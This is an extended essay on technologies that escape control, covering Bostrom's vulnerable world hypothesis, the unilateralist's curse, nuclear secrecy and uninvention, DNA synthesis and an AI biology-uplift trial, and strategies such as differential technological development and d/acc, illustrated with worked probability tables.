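In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had also found an easy way to set one off, by passing an electric current through a piece of metal placed between two sheets of glass.

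In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard wants other physicists to stop publishing, but he can't persuade them without explaining why, and each explanation reveals the secret to another person. Suppose he convinces the American government, which then closes every university physics department. The dismissed physicists wonder what the danger could be, and some of them work it out. One of them shares the discovery to impress his colleagues, or publishes it because he thinks the ban is wrong. Even if no American talks, scientists abroad make the same discovery.

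The government could instead try to restrict the materials by banning the manufacture of glass and seizing batteries, but people would hide some, and broken glass would lie around the countryside for years. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities, live without electricity, and endure police raids and summary executions for possessing forbidden materials.

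Nuclear weapons are hard to make, but not because of the energy they release. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. The basic design is not the main obstacle either. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran an exercise called the Nth Country Experiment. Three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons succeeded in designing one using only unclassified sources (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*).

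The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium comes from reactors, and enriching uranium means separating two forms of the metal that are chemically almost identical. Dennis notes that after running an enormous enrichment plant for a year, the United States had enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but would not have had enough for another until January 1946. Governments can look for such plants, inspect them and refuse to sell parts for them, which is one reason only nine states have nuclear weapons.

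The chokepoint depends on the methods people have found so far, and a better method could remove it. Bostrom would therefore discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which might need less energy and a smaller plant. He thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build.

### The arithmetic of many actors

The number of people who can build a dangerous technology matters even if almost all of them are harmless. Suppose each of N people independently has a probability p of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, the results are as follows.

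| People able to cause a disaster | Chance of at least one disaster | Average number of disasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

The risk also accumulates over time. If the one-in-a-million chance applies to each person every year, 10,000 people present a risk of about 1 percent in one year and 39 percent over 50 years.

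These figures assume independence, which fails if a single factor affects everyone's chances. Suppose there is an even chance that the recipe in circulation contains an error that makes it useless to everybody, and that otherwise each person's chance of causing a disaster is two in a million. The average chance is still one in a million. But with a million people, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63 percent to 43 percent, because half the time the recipe doesn't work for anyone. If one disaster does happen, there are more likely to be others.

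Independence also fails when people react to one another. Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea, making a second disaster more likely without changing the chance of a first. But governments would probably respond to the first attack with much stricter controls, which would lower the chance of a second.

The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. People who go to the trouble of acquiring a weapon are not a random sample of the population, so a thousand members of a violent sect could easily be more dangerous than a million hobbyists.

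Making people less inclined to cause harm reduces the risk of disaster less when many people have the means. If 10,000 people have them, halving each person's chance of causing a disaster halves the risk. If 10 million do, the same change still leaves the chance of disaster above 99 percent. Nobody knows in advance which situation a new technology will create. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent.

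### When everyone means well

A dangerous technology can also be released because somebody honestly misjudges it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and can each release something without the others' consent. If each acts on their own judgment, they will release too much, because the decision in effect falls to whoever is most optimistic.

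An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), gives a simple model in which releasing an invention has a true value of −1, meaning that it does harm. Each inventor estimates this value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low and has a standard deviation of 1. A single inventor will mistake the invention for a beneficial one about 16 percent of the time. With four inventors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and releases it is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. If the ten averaged their estimates before acting, they would make this mistake less than 0.1 percent of the time.

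One of the paper's historical examples is the settler who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done and had not. Another is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and all four kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, believed that nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. It is still debatable whether they were wrong to do so, but their decision alone was enough to reveal what all four governments had chosen to keep secret.

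Inventors could counter the bias toward release by talking to one another first, though this may be impossible if the information itself is dangerous. They could also follow a rule about who decides. Even a rule that the tallest inventor decides would remove the bias, since height is unrelated to optimism.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that sensible people would correct for the unilateralist's curse without any rule. A scientist's decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, and if they have, they may have noticed a problem that she missed. But she can't always hold back too, because if everyone reasoned this way, she could infer nothing from the others' silence. Acting alone, each scientist does best by publishing some of the time. In one of the article's examples, a paper is equally likely to do good or harm, and 15 scientists each judge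 which it will do with 75 percent accuracy. A scientist with a favorable impression should publish with a probability of about 15 percent. By my calculation, this still performs poorly. A harmful paper would be published about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone trusted a favorable impression, and a useful one would go unpublished about 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

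*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people acting alone have often done great good. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in his Vienna clinic wash their hands when most of his profession saw no need to, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that their principle might not have done more good than harm if people had always followed it. But doctors could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong. History is less reassuring about releases that nobody can undo, such as that of the rabbits.

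### Can people uninvent a weapon?

Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disagree in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Physics textbooks will survive, but designing a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it. If they retire without training successors, a later government would have to repeat much of the original process of invention.

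Their main evidence, summarized in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is how little written information helped the countries that had it. Soviet designers had Fuchs's detailed description, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, and set out simply to copy the American bomb. It took them four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also tried to copy it, with help from scientists who had worked on the original, and took longer still. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad but had not learned to use all of it by the 1991 Gulf War.

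Dennis adds that designers at Livermore, the United States' new second weapons laboratory, could read everything Los Alamos knew, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two weapons, but this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's program.

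Some of these delays have other explanations. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had wrecked, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The Livermore designers were trying out new materials and methods. All of these programs except Iraq's eventually produced a bomb. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably won't stop it.

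Groups without a state behind them have had more trouble. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had plenty of money and several trained scientists. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and released what it had made in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, far fewer than it had wanted to kill. Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons but never managed to use either.

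Uninvention would work better for advanced weapons than for simple ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people who took short cuts might build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly if they had the fissile material. Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal could never be uninvented, because one sentence would be enough to explain how to rebuild it. Machines can also make a skill unnecessary, as happened when manufacturers automated PCR.

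For these reasons, supporters of disarmament now consider more than skills. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons program as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as more of this system is dismantled. This process is the reverse of entrenchment. A government could still rebuild its nuclear weapons, but it would need years, and its neighbors might notice.

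### What cheap DNA and AI have changed

Someone who wanted to work with a dangerous virus once had to find a sample of it. Researchers can now build some viruses from DNA that companies make to order from a written sequence. The price of that DNA has fallen from several dollars a letter around 2000 to less than ten cents. In 2002, researchers in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from DNA they bought by mail. About 15 years later, a Canadian team did the same with horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox, for roughly $100,000.

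Both teams were experienced virologists, so the work still took skill even though cheap DNA had removed the need for a sample. Cheap DNA had also created a possible new chokepoint, since many of the companies that sell it check orders for dangerous sequences. Bostrom suggests keeping DNA synthesis as a service provided by a few closely monitored companies, rather than letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. A laboratory with its own machine could make DNA without placing an order that a company might check.

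Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might reduce the need for skill. They do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but those tests can't show whether the models help a beginner do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

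Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), and they tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

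So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out parts of a real attempt, including obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps together, which probably made the work easier than it would be in practice. But AI companies have released considerably more capable models since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

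More than half of the beginners in the group without AI managed to grow cells using only the internet. The organizers had expected this to be difficult without a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Video can evidently teach some of the skill that written instructions leave out, so this part of the barrier may have fallen before chatbots existed.

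A modest effect could still matter if many people try. As long as the risk is small, it rises almost in proportion to the number of people who can succeed, so if AI increased that number from 10,000 to 14,000, the 1 percent risk in the table would become 1.4 percent. AI may also help people with some training more than it helps beginners. Beginners in the trial often could not tell when the AI was wrong about a DNA sequence or a reagent, but a biology graduate might notice the error.

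### The inventor's choice

An inventor who foresees all this may try to keep quiet, as Leo Szilard did. He patented the chain reaction in 1934, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), and later assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, he urged physicists in other countries not to publish anything that would help Germany build a bomb.

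In March 1939 Szilard discussed his proposal to keep fission results secret with Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi in Washington. Teller agreed with him. Fermi did not, but said he would accept the majority's view. Within days they learned that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published a similar result, and the French physicists went on publishing. Secrecy required every group's agreement, since any one of them could end it by publishing. *Nuclear Fission* (1986) shows that the possibility of an immensely destructive bomb was by then common knowledge, so it was also too late to hide the general idea. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year after Szilard's first attempt.

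The later secrecy may have delayed one method of building a reactor, but did no more than that. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on their own measurement, which made graphite look unsuitable, and used heavy water, which was much scarcer. How much this mattered is uncertain, since Germany decided in 1941 not to attempt a project on the American scale.

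A story recounted by Nielsen lends some support to Bowyer's view that public debate is pointless in such a case and the inventor should decide alone. In the 1970s Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told an interviewer that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to describe it. That hint prompted another physicist who read the interview to look for the method, and he worked out a design, though he could not have built the bomb without plutonium.

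However, if others will soon have the same idea, silence gains only a little time and leaves everyone else unprepared. Bowyer admits that he may misclassify an invention and that other inventors may choose differently. If ten inventors with the same idea all followed his advice, they would be like the ten in the model, who release a harmful invention 82 percent of the time.

People can also debate a technology publicly without explaining how to build it. The warning about mirror bacteria, for example, came long before anyone knew how to make them. Debate can even make a technology more controllable, for instance by persuading governments to require DNA companies to check their orders.

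Bowyer is fairly relaxed about the inventions that do spread. He argues that most people mean well and that technology amplifies the good majority along with the bad minority, so the ratio of good to harm stays about the same. That is reasonable if the majority can repair the harm the minority does. It is much less reasonable for a weapon that could kill millions, because no number of well-meaning owners could undo an attack by one other owner.

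An inventor soon loses the power to decide how a technology is used. In the summer of 1939, afraid that Germany would get the atomic bomb first, Leo Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the danger. By 1945 Szilard wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb over an uninhabited area instead of dropping it on a city, but the decision belonged to the government, which bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

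## How do beneficial and dangerous uncontrollable technologies differ?

The English doctor Edward Jenner lost control of his invention as completely as Szilard did, but with much better results. In 1796 he infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease that people caught from cattle, and found that the boy then resisted smallpox. He published the method in 1798. A doctor could take fluid from one patient's blister and use it to vaccinate the next, so the supply renewed itself wherever it went. By 1803, when a Spanish expedition carried the vaccine across the Atlantic, neither Jenner nor any government could have recalled it. The expedition kept the vaccine alive in orphan boys, vaccinating a few at a time so that one of them always had a fresh blister.

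Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). A global vaccination campaign ended it, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. It is the only human disease to have been eradicated. Losing a virus from the wild is as hard to undo as losing a species of tiger, but almost everyone welcomed the eradication of smallpox.

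The United States and Russia each keep live smallpox virus in a high-security laboratory, so the virus is not quite extinct. WHO inspectors visited the American laboratory, in Atlanta, in April and May 2026. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, the WHO originally planned to destroy both stocks in 1993 but delayed under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted the virus for research. Other governments wanted it destroyed, and Dawn reports that the issue has been debated repeatedly since 1986.

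Destroying the stocks would remove the risk that they escape, but researchers would lose the option of studying the live virus if smallpox came back. It would also achieve less now than in 1993, since skilled virologists could probably rebuild the virus from its published sequence, as the Canadian team rebuilt horsepox. No one can be sure that the official stocks are the only ones, either. In July 2014 an inspector found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room at the National Institutes of Health near Washington (Haslam, *The FBI’s Hunt for Missing Ebola Samples at Fort Detrick*).

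Antibiotics are a more mixed case, because using them also makes them less effective. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little would breed resistant bacteria. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with less competition. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, sometimes across species. Resistance therefore spreads by itself, although a government could close the factories that make the drug. In *The Lancet* in 2022, Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Antibiotics almost certainly prevent many more deaths than that, since surgeons and cancer doctors also rely on them.

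### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In this scheme, vaccination is white and antibiotics are a very pale gray. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

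Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn of possible inventions contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

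Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade. Today 15 percent would be more than 1.2 billion people. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the people then living. He set the threshold below extinction to identify dangers bad enough to justify drastic remedies, such as much more surveillance. He leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

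Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. A Type-1 technology makes mass destruction too easy, as his imaginary bomb of glass and metal does. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage the technology can do. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, but civilization would probably last only a few years if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions.

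A Type-2a technology gives powerful states a reason to cause mass destruction. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could hide nuclear missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to escape retaliation by attacking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that struck first might then have survived almost unharmed, and fear that the other side would strike first could have been enough to start a war.

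With a Type-2b technology, many people each have a reason to do a little damage, though nobody can do great damage alone. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the climate by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He suspects that half of the world's people would act in a way that is disastrous in combination if it saved each of them a small share of their income, perhaps less than 1 percent.

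A Type-0 technology carries a hidden risk, so even people who cooperated perfectly would mistakenly decide to use it. For example, a physics experiment might turn ordinary matter into "strange" matter in a reaction that consumed the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

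### Does technology amplify a well-meaning majority?

Bowyer is right that the ratio of good to harm stays about the same as technology spreads if the average benefit and harm per user stay constant. Suppose that each user of a technology gains $100, and that one user in a million misuses it at a cost of C dollars. With N users, the total gain is 100N dollars and the average total harm is C × N/1,000,000 dollars, so the ratio doesn't depend on N. If a misuse costs $20 million, the technology does five times as much good as harm whether a thousand people have it or a billion. If a misuse costs more than $100 million, harm outweighs benefit however many users there are.

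This also requires technology to amplify good and harm equally. Suppose a new version doubles each user's gain to $200 but increases the harm from each misuse tenfold, to $200 million. The total gain and the average harm are now equal, even though people are as well-intentioned as before.

Bowyer's claim fails when one misuse can destroy everything, because the other users then lose their gains too. The expected benefit is therefore 100N multiplied by the chance that nobody misuses the technology.

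| Users | Total gain if nobody misuses it | Chance that nobody does | Gain people can expect to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $1 million | 99% | $990,000 |
| 100,000 | $10 million | 90.5% | $9 million |
| 1,000,000 | $100 million | 36.8% | $37 million |
| 5,000,000 | $500 million | 0.7% | $3.4 million |
| 10,000,000 | $1 billion | 0.005% | $45,000 |

Up to about a million users, each new user adds more benefit than they put at risk. After that, spreading the technology reduces the benefit people can expect to keep, even though only one person in a million would misuse it.

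The table still understates the loss, because it leaves out everything else that a misuse would destroy. If the loss were only one year of the world's output, roughly $100 trillion, each user, including the first, would add an average loss of $100 million in return for a gain of $100.

### Five things to ask about a technology

The most important difference is whether the outcome depends on the worst user or the average user. A malicious doctor in 1850 could harm his own patients, but he could not take away the immunity of other doctors' patients. The harm from Bostrom's easily made bomb depends on the worst user, whereas antibiotic resistance depends on the average user, because doctors, patients and farmers breed it by using the drugs for ordinary reasons. Governments can therefore make progress against resistance by persuading most people to use fewer antibiotics, but persuading most people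 does little good when one person who refuses can cause the harm.

A society can tolerate bad users of a technology if each can do only limited damage. A drunk driver may kill several people, but the crash doesn't spread to cars across the country. A self-spreading organism may keep doing damage until it runs out of hosts.

A destructive technology is also less dangerous if defense spreads as fast as attack. Smallpox vaccination kept pace with the disease in this way. If each case would infect five people in an unprotected population, immunizing slightly more than 80 percent of people brings the reproduction number below 1. Vaccinators therefore didn't have to reach everybody, and the people they missed were safer too.

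Whether defense keeps up can depend on how much effort both sides make. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models an attacker and a defender who search the same software for flaws. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not found. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds x of them at random. The attacker then has, on average, x(10 − x)/10 usable flaws. That is 1.6 if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. Better tools for finding flaws on both sides would help attackers at first and defenders later.

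Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. An army that can guard only half of its border leaves the attacker a way around, but an army twice as large can guard all of it. The pattern appears when there are few enough weak points for the defender to cover them all and the defense works wherever it is in place. Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions, because nobody can build enough interceptors to cover the whole sky. If each interceptor stops its missile 80 percent of the time, an average of 2 missiles will get through in an attack of 10 and 20 in an attack of 100, so more missiles hit their targets when both sides build more.

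The software result depends on the basic model's simplifying assumptions that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, many users install patches months late. The model is still a useful warning against calling a technology "offensive" or "defensive" without specifying how much of it people have.

A shift toward defense doesn't always help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because modest forces are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they spend heavily on arms and any wars they fight are large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. So if attack starts with a large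 advantage, a new defensive technology could leave both states worse off unless it shifts the balance far enough toward defense.

Uncontrollable technologies also differ in whether the people they harm agreed to the risk. Children who breathed lead from gasoline had not agreed, and neither had the peoples of the Americas and Australia who were harmed by European ocean travel. Bostrom suggests that for them it amounted to a black ball drawn by somebody else. Even vaccination can put people at risk without their agreement. Emergent BioSolutions (2026), which sells the United States a smallpox vaccine for emergencies, warns that a vaccinated person can pass the live vaccine virus to close contacts, who then run the same risks. The self-spreading vaccines that some scientists propose for wild animals would pass from animal to animal by design. The British Parliament made smallpox vaccination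 compulsory for infants in 1853 and, after decades of protest, let parents object on grounds of conscience in 1898.

Lack of consent is a better guide to whether people have been wronged than to how dangerous a technology is. Nearly everything affects someone who did not agree to it, sometimes for the better, as when people are protected by their neighbors' immunity to a disease.

Finally, it matters whether people can correct their errors. If Jenner's vaccine had done more harm than good, doctors could have stopped using it, and the vaccine virus would soon have stopped spreading. In principle, a city could also remove *Wolbachia* by releasing enough uninfected mosquitoes. Australia had no comparable way to remove the rabbit virus that escaped from Wardang Island.

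| Technology | Whose behavior decides | Damage one user can do | Does defense keep up? | Did those harmed consent? | Can people correct errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallpox vaccination in 1950 | Average user | Small | It is the defense | Mostly | Yes |
| Antibiotics | Average user | Usually small | Partly, with new drugs | Often not | Slowly |
| Sharing music files | Average user | Small | Partly, with cheap streaming | No | Partly |
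| Bostrom's easily made bomb | Worst user | A city | No | No | No |
| Mirror bacteria | Worst or most careless user | No known limit | Probably not | No | Probably not |

Some of these questions matter more than others. Sharing music files does poorly on consent, and nobody can recall the files, but this is tolerable because no single user can do much damage. Mirror bacteria would be dangerous even if everyone had agreed to the experiment. A technology is most worrying when the outcome depends on its worst user, who can do unlimited damage and faces no adequate defense. The other users' good intentions then hardly matter.

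### Cases that the questions get wrong

Nuclear-armed submarines meet almost every criterion for a dangerous technology. A single crew could destroy many cities, no defense can reliably stop the missiles, the people in those cities have not consented to the risk, and nobody could undo the attack. Yet many strategists think these submarines made nuclear war less likely by removing the advantage of striking first.

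A missile shield may be dangerous even though it can't destroy a city and its owner can switch it off. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, recalls that many analysts feared President Reagan's proposed shield would make a first strike more tempting. A shield that stops only some missiles protects its owner better if the owner strikes first. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and one has a shield that stops 80 percent of those fired at it. If its rival strikes first with all 100, 20 get through. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 90 of the rival's missiles, only 10 remain to fire back, and 2 get through.

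The criteria give the wrong answer for both weapons because they treat each technology in isolation, while the danger depends on how it affects other people's decisions. Anyone applying them should also ask how a rival will respond. This makes the answer less certain, because a rival's response can be hard to predict. Experts disagreed, for example, about how the Soviet Union would react to Reagan's missile shield.

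The same technology can also be beneficial in one setting and dangerous in another. While smallpox was common and killed about three in ten of those who caught it, the vaccine's benefits far outweighed its side effects. Once vaccination had eliminated the disease, people still risked the side effects but no longer gained the benefit, and the United States ended routine vaccination in 1972. Emergent BioSolutions reports suspected heart inflammation in about 5.7 of every 1,000 people who receive its vaccine for the first time. At that rate, vaccinating 10 million such people would cause about 57,000 suspected cases, though the true rate could be a third of that or more than twice as high. A government might accept that risk during a smallpox epidemic, but not otherwise.

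The stored virus has become more dangerous over the same period. An escaped virus would have met widespread immunity around 1970, but most people under 45 have never had the vaccine, according to Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn*. This also leaves them more vulnerable to related viruses. CIDRAP's *Is mpox here to stay?* reports that one of these, mpox, now spreads continuously among residents of the United States.

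Bostrom's urn is misleading here because it suggests that a ball has its color before anyone draws it. He partly allows for this by saying that vulnerabilities can open and close. For example, an easy way to make bombs would stop threatening civilization if someone invented an affordable protection against them, though he doubts that this is possible.

### Changing the order of invention

If the danger of a technology depends on what else exists, the order of invention matters. This is the idea behind differential technological development, a policy Bostrom named in 2002. Its supporters try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Even a technological determinist who thinks people will eventually build everything they can has a reason to care about the order.

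In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg cites an ancient precedent, the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They taught cities how to withstand sieges, hoping to make aggression impractical. Sandberg also points out that people could have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Vaccines might then have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

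Small changes in when technologies arrive can greatly change the risk of disaster. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a good defense in 15, and that each unprotected year carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. The risk over the five-year gap is about 10 percent. Bringing the defense forward or delaying the danger by three years reduces it to about 4 percent. Bringing the defense forward by three years and delaying the danger by two removes the gap altogether. But if no defense is possible, delay only postpones the danger, as Bostrom acknowledges.

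Several kinds of technology can protect people from dangerous ones. Engineers can change the dangerous device itself, as they did when they added electronic locks to American nuclear weapons in the 1960s. They can protect people without changing the device much, as seat belts do in cars. Or they can replace it, as solar panels can replace coal. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89 percent, so subsidies for early buyers also make panels cheaper for later ones.

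The unilateralist's curse also becomes an advantage in funding protective technology, because a useful defense needs only one funder who sees its value.

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a variant called d/acc. The "d" stands for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralized", and "acc" for "acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to develop technologies that make defense easier without giving more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which buildings already filter their air and people carry devices that detect the virus. When 60 percent of them wear masks after a warning and stay home if they test positive, the reproduction number falls below 1 and the disease dies out.

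Buterin insists on decentralization because a central authority may itself cause the danger or misjudge it. His examples include the WHO's slowness to accept that Covid spread through the air. Bostrom and Buterin would probably agree about filtering the air, but in 2002 Bostrom also recommended surveillance as a protective technology, and Buterin would regard much of that surveillance as a threat.

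As their disagreement suggests, a major objection to both policies is that people often can't tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen notes that in 2002 Bostrom also wanted people to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, partly because it might help them control nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few would now call this a safety measure. Vaccines are clearly protective in most circumstances, but an army could vaccinate its own soldiers and then release the disease with less risk to itself. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the difficulty is more general, because the same deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it.

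Experts can also miss a dangerous use. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers then translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, made the opposite mistake when he said it would make war impossible.

These failures are good evidence against sorting whole fields, such as biotechnology, into safe and dangerous, but weaker evidence against sorting specific devices. For example, it is hard to think of a way to attack anyone with better ventilation or a seat belt. Sandberg adds that people can predict a danger more reliably when it follows from what defines the technology. Long before physicists could build a nuclear bomb, they knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear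 reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Cryptographers know that a large quantum computer could break most of today's encryption, so they are already replacing it with methods that such a computer could not break.

Buterin thought the strongest criticism of his proposal was that if dangerous AI is only a few years away, people can't wait for better defenses and must also slow the dangerous work. He partly accepted this and discussed making the users and makers of AI liable for damage. If that was not enough, he favored giving international bodies a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This would centralize a lot of power, though he tried to limit it by exempting consumer devices and requiring several bodies to agree.

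He remains doubtful about slowing technology in general, because whoever cheats will get ahead. He grants that restraint has worked for a time with nuclear weapons, but thinks it can't work forever. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, is more hopeful, because people have given up or restricted asbestos, CFCs and the pesticide DDT, even where the industries were very profitable. But a country that gave up one of these substances lost little to a rival that kept using it, which would not be true of a decisive new weapon.

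## Does competition make proliferation inevitable?

Buterin's worry that whoever cheats will get ahead is the core of a longer argument, which people who call a technology unstoppable often leave unstated. In full it has five steps:

1. The technology gives its holders an advantage.
2. Rivals cannot trust one another to abstain from it.
3. Those who abstain lose, or must imitate those who do not.
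4. No authority stands above the rivals and can make them all abstain.
5. Therefore someone eventually builds every technology that is attainable and advantageous, and it spreads.

The rivals can be companies as well as states. A mill owner who kept his handlooms after his neighbors bought power looms could not match their prices, so he had to buy power looms too or close. Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023) lists rivalry between nations as one incentive among several, along with profit, a research culture that rewards open publication, the need to deal with problems such as climate change, and the ego of inventors. Several of these would remain even if every government trusted every other. Companies would still want to sell new drugs, and biologists would still be curious.

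### How much is determined?

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the classic economic version of technological determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that industrial technology follows a single path, so that no society could reach the steam mill without passing through the age of the hand mill, or nuclear power without first mastering electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence: inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time; technology advances in small steps, and nobody in 1700 was trying to extract power from the atom; and scientists can predict in general terms what people will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

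Heilbroner explained the order in which technologies appear by what people knew and what they could manufacture. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders. In the 18th century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble making a piston fit its cylinder.

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, which is good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell. But both men lived in a country where telegraph companies would pay well for such a device, so we can learn little from their case about what happens when a society does not want an invention or forbids it.

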